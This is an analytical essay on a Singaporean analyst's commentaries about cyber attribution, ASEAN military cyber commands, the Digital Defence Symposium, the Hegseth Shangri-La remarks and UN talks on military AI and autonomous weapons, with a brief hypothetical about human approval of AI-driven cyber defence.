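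Six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Tan (2022) judged in *Bytes from Ukraine* that cyberattacks had only supported Russia's conventional operations, although many people had expected a war fought largely in cyberspace. He was more worried about what he called "cyber tantrums", attacks that express anger at a country's decisions. Examples included attacks on Lithuanian government websites after Lithuania applied sanctions against Russia, and a call to attack Singapore's government after it refused entry to an Indonesian preacher. Drawing on Microsoft's disclosures, he named Russia as the attacker of Ukrainian infrastructure, but he thought it was often unclear who was behind the tantrums. He advised expecting some attacks to succeed and preparing the public for them.

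Resilience suits this problem well, because someone who attacks a website to make a point achieves less if the site is back in an hour and nobody panics.

In *China-based hacking groups*, Tan (2023) examined the dispute over Volt Typhoon and Storm-0558, after reports that a state-sponsored group based in China had targeted US critical infrastructure. As an analyst, he can discuss links between hackers and states more freely than a government can. In PRISM, he had already blamed North Korea for hacking Sony and Chinese hackers for breaking into Vietnamese intelligence networks.

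### What Singapore has done since

Singapore has since become a little more open about its attackers, though there is no evidence that Tan's writing influenced it. On 18 July 2025 K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. The security company Mandiant, which named the group, links it to China. When reporters raised this the next day, the minister called the link "speculative" and would not discuss it (RSIS commentary, 2025). According to the commentary, Singapore prefers technical attribution, which relies on forensic evidence of an attacker's methods, to political attribution, which relies on intelligence.

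The Chinese embassy still complained of "groundless smears and accusations", as Reuters reported in *China denies link to espionage group accused of attacking Singapore critical infrastructure*. Leaving the country unnamed did not prevent a public dispute, but it may have kept the dispute small. Louise Marie Hurel points out in RUSI's *What Singapore's First Public Cyber Attribution Tells Us* that the embassy addressed its statement to newspapers rather than the government.

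Hurel calls Singapore's approach "naming without (fully) naming". Tan presented Australia's unnamed accusation as a first step, after which Australia would name the state if the attacks continued. Hurel, by contrast, thinks Singapore may never intend to name the state, because coming this close already sends a strong signal.

The next disclosure fits her reading better. In February 2026 the government revealed Operation Cyber Guardian, its response to a UNC3886 campaign against the telecommunications sector. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, described the campaign later that year in *Keynote address by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026). She called the group "an Advanced Persistent Threat actor", a technical term that does not name a country. This does not prove Tan wrong, since governments may reveal a campaign long after they discover it, and the attackers may not have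 ignored the warning of July 2025.

In October 2026 Shanmugam, by then a senior minister, announced a new strategy that will use the "best available" AI models for cyber defence. CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) says the aim is to act earlier, at national scale and at the speed of the attackers. Tan had asked for faster detection in 2018, when the main worry was intruders who stayed hidden for months. He might be less comfortable with "national scale". In 2017 he objected to a government shield because it would be a prime target, and the same objection could apply if the state runs much of the new defence itself.

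## What has he said about AI and the military use of digital technology?

Tan has said very little about AI. He made a passing remark in his 2017 piece on fake news and wrote a few sentences in two RSIS Commentaries, from July 2025 and July 2026. He does not seem to have written anything devoted to AI governance or to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Both commentaries are about defence and cyber policy, and they mention AI as one more thing that makes other countries' armed forces hard to assess.

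### Cyber commands and accountability

Militaries in ASEAN are building cyber commands, units that defend networks and may also attack those of others. In *Strengthening Multilateralism in Cyber and Information Domains*, Tan worries that they are doing so with little accountability for who uses these capabilities, when, where and how. He calls the domains they work in "inherently opaque". A neighbouring country can see a new frigate but not what a cyber unit can do or has already done, so it may assume the worst.

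He wants governments to discuss when a military should use its cyber capabilities, how to cooperate with several security partners without giving up sovereignty, and what to build first. He devotes two sentences to AI, saying that AI and autonomous systems have added to the uncertainty between states, and that states need to talk about "the human element" in decisions and leadership. He does not say whether a person should approve each operation, or how well a commander should understand a system before using it.

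Tan asks who acted, when and how, but he does not apply these questions to AI. They would be a decent start if, for example, a military's AI agent detected an intruder and within seconds disabled the server the attack seemed to come from, which turned out to belong to a hospital in a neighbouring country. That country's government would ask whether an officer ordered the action or the software selected it automatically. An officer who had to approve every step might be too slow to stop the intrusion, but one who approved everything in advance would leave most of the decisions to the software.

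The timing of the passage may explain why it raises questions without answering them. It appeared the day before the third Digital Defence Symposium, a conference that RSIS runs with ASEAN's defence cyber centre, the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE). According to RSIS's *The 3rd Digital Defence Symposium* (2025), the first panel discussed how militaries should balance technology with "the human element of leadership, morale, and decision-making". Several of Tan's other questions match the programme, so the commentary is probably closer to an agenda than to a statement of his position. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK strengthens cyber defence cooperation across Asia-Pacific region* reports that speakers covered how to combine AI and autonomous systems ethically with human judgement, but does not report what they concluded.

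A year later, a Singaporean official took a more definite position on the question Tan had raised, though it was still far from a rule. In *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, Joseph Leong (2026) told the next symposium that AI agents were already hunting malware and analysing millions of log entries on their own. "Machines cannot carry responsibility," he said, so people and institutions must, and senior officers could not leave the matter to their IT teams.

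### What he asks of militaries

Tan's most useful proposal in the 2025 commentary is that ASEAN's armed forces should explain how they will follow the eleven cyber norms, especially in peacetime, when states harass one another below the threshold of armed conflict. A digital ministry's promise to follow them is worth less if the cyber command has never agreed to it. Leong called implementation by the defence sector "the next step" in July 2026, though there is no sign that he took the idea from Tan.

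Tan argues that states should share information as a form of self-help, because even the most capable state cannot fend off every attack. They should do so through platforms that all parties are comfortable with. He also asks militaries to find out which kinds of cooperation with private firms work, whether these would work in countries with different laws, and how much support companies at home and abroad would give in a crisis. The last seems the hardest to determine, because a foreign company also answers to its own government. Tan does not suggest how a military might secure such help in advance.

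He is more cautious about disinformation. States have little agreement on how to govern behaviour in the information domain, and even less on military operations there, yet armed forces are doing more to defend against foreign campaigns. Tan accepts this if they uphold transparency, accountability and public trust. These conditions are sensible, but militaries don't usually explain their operations, and the public cannot judge a covert campaign it does not know about. He does not say who would oversee the work or whether a military may try to influence its own citizens. An army that claimed to decide what is true would presumably risk the loss of trust he warned governments about in 2017.

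He is blunter about ASEAN. It has a cyber training centre in Bangkok and another in Singapore, a defence network, ACICE and a regional emergency response team. Tan calls ASEAN itself a confidence-building measure, but says it lacks "actionable outcomes" on how international law applies and on what to do about attacks by states. This is unsurprising given what he and Ang had written about ASEAN's preference for ambiguity. He then recommends another meeting, which is a little odd, though he calls the symposium only "a small step".

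### The reply to Hegseth

The Shangri-La Dialogue is a much larger annual security conference in Singapore. On 30 May 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the audience that the region needed combat power rather than more conferences, and that he wanted "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs" (*Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue*, 2026).

Tan replied a month later in *Defence Diplomacy in a Time of Digital Threats*. He uses "defence diplomacy" to mean contacts between armed forces and defence ministries that build trust and lower the risk of conflict. He contrasted Hegseth's speech with one by ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, who had asked for practical cooperation and respect for the region's rules.

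Tan argues that arms alone cannot secure the digital domain, for two reasons. First, governments can tell military threats from civilian ones on land, at sea and in the air, but a digital threat affects both sectors, making it unclear who should deal with it. Second, digital tools are cheap and have both civilian and military uses, so he says a state that is "arming to the teeth" may still not be safe.

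The first reason is too simple. Undersea cables carry civilian data through waters that navies patrol, and Tan himself includes them among the digital concerns states have raised. The second is sound, but it shows only that weapons have limits. As Tan had recognised in 2018, cheap, easily hidden tools are also hard to control by agreement.

Hegseth was also less hostile to diplomacy than Tan's phrase "stinging rebuke" suggests. In the same speech, Hegseth defended more frequent meetings with Chinese officers as a way to "reduce the risk of miscalculation" and called this dialogue "a practical guardrail". Tan justifies defence diplomacy in almost the same terms. Hegseth mainly complained that some allies spend too little on defence, and Tan says diplomacy is no reason to cut security spending.

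Hegseth and Tan disagree mainly about whether rules are worth anything without force behind them. Hegseth thinks they are not, which is a bleak message for a state too small to supply much force. Tan argues that like-minded states can settle on acceptable practices even without wider agreement. States cannot agree at the UN on which digital threats matter, and he thinks the Shangri-La Dialogue covers too many topics to deal with any one of these threats precisely. A specialised forum would let militaries concentrate on the digital domain and work out what is acceptable in it.

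### The Regulation Paradox

Tan returns to AI near the end of the 2026 commentary, where he borrows the term "Regulation Paradox" from Singapore's defence minister. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, Chan (2026) had told the Shangri-La Dialogue that governments may stifle innovation if they regulate a technology too early, but that norms become entrenched and hard to reverse if they wait too long. This is similar to the Collingridge dilemma in technology policy, although there the problem with acting early is that nobody yet knows what harm the technology will do.

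Tan says that ASEAN's digital ambitions need a robust security architecture. He wants additional rules for AI, ransomware and underwater infrastructure, but he does not propose any. Their purpose is unclear because he describes them as rules "to protect the use of" AI and ransomware. He presumably means protection against misuse. For AI, the phrase could refer to securing a military's systems from tampering or to restricting what the military does with them, and those would need quite different rules.

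He also does not say whether acting too early or too late is the greater danger with AI. For military AI, acting too late looks worse, because habits of using it are already forming. Leong mentioned PROMPTFLUX, malware that used a live AI model to rewrite parts of its own code and avoid detection, and defenders are already using AI agents against such threats. Lost innovation is also a weaker objection to limits on weapons than to limits on commercial software.

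Voluntary norms might ease the problem, since states can revise them more easily than a treaty. That argument would fit Tan's general approach, but he does not apply it to AI. Chan proposes letting coalitions of "the able and willing" test ideas before larger bodies agree on them. Chan also said no government wants an AI-enabled weapons system it cannot control, and that Singapore had worked with the Netherlands and South Korea to convene talks on governing military AI.

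### Does the symposium produce anything?

Both commentaries recommend the Digital Defence Symposium and appeared in the weeks just before it met. Tan discloses that his employer co-organises the symposium, but he is not a neutral judge of its value.

The symposium began in 2023. ASEAN's defence ministers had established ACICE, the other organiser, in June 2021 to improve cooperation against cyberattacks and disinformation. RSIS's *The 2nd Digital Defence Symposium* (2024) and the later accounts by RSIS and Singapore's Ministry of Defence (2026), in *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience*, give these figures:

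| Year | Participants | Countries | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 200 | 22 | Cyber and information trends, and what they mean for defence |
| 2025 | More than 300 | 35, counting international organisations | Securing common digital frontiers |
| 2026 | More than 300 | 35 | Digital and information resilience |

The range of participants is probably the best argument for it. The 2024 speakers included an officer from the US Indo-Pacific Command, the head of a cyber institute at a Chinese think tank, and people from Microsoft and the Thai and Malaysian armed forces. Senior officials also hold private meetings on the sidelines, which should help if one of them later has to ask a counterpart in a neighbouring country whether an attack was deliberate.

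But this benefit is hard to demonstrate, because nobody can count misunderstandings that did not happen. RSIS's accounts of the 2024 and 2025 meetings describe discussions and report no agreed outcomes. Leong said in 2026 that the symposium "must not just be a talk-shop", which suggests the organisers are aware of the criticism.

Most of the practical results are recent or still planned. ACICE and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, held a workshop on the cyber norms for ASEAN states in April 2026 and scheduled another for August. ACICE has also run a first training course with the United States. In 2027, when Singapore chairs the ASEAN defence ministers' meeting, it plans to work with the other members on guidelines for how defence establishments should carry out the norms, and to host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise alongside the fifth symposium. The ministry describes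 the exercise as hands-on technical training for military cyber teams.

The guidelines would be close to what Tan asked for in 2025, and the exercise would be much more than discussion. But these are mainly ACICE's achievements, and it might have managed them without an annual conference. Leong did not connect any of them specifically to AI.

The Shangri-La Dialogue has produced a more concrete result. On the day of Hegseth's speech, Singapore and its partners launched GUIDE there, a set of principles for protecting underwater infrastructure, with 17 countries taking part. An article in Small Wars Journal cites it as a sign that such conferences are more than political grandstanding. Tan does not mention GUIDE, which would have helped his argument against Hegseth but weakened his claim that the Dialogue is too broad for specific problems. The principles are not legally binding, and Chan described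 turning them into "real capabilities" as work still to be done.

On balance, Tan's case for the symposium is reasonable, mostly because he expects so little from it. A two-day meeting costs almost nothing compared with a submarine, so a few useful contacts might justify it. There is not yet much evidence that the symposium changes how militaries behave.

### UN talks on military AI

In his 2026 commentary, Tan notes in passing that UN groups are working on military AI and on lethal autonomous weapons. The two sets of talks are separate, and neither had produced binding rules by late 2026.

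The talks on military AI in general are the newer of the two. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General in 2024 to collect views and write a report, and in 2025 it called for a three-day informal exchange to discuss the result, as Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) explain in *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*. The exchange was held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, about two weeks before Tan's commentary appeared. It was the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy thought the exchange might lead to a permanent forum, but warned that the great powers were reluctant to make norms together.

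On 30 October a committee of the General Assembly adopted a third resolution on military AI with the support of 171 states. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. UNIDIR was also preparing a forum for governments, companies and researchers. ABC News reports in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) that UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do but said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund the centre behind it.

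The talks on autonomous weapons are much older and have come closer to considering a treaty. They take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating limits on machines that kill without human control. On 21 November the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.
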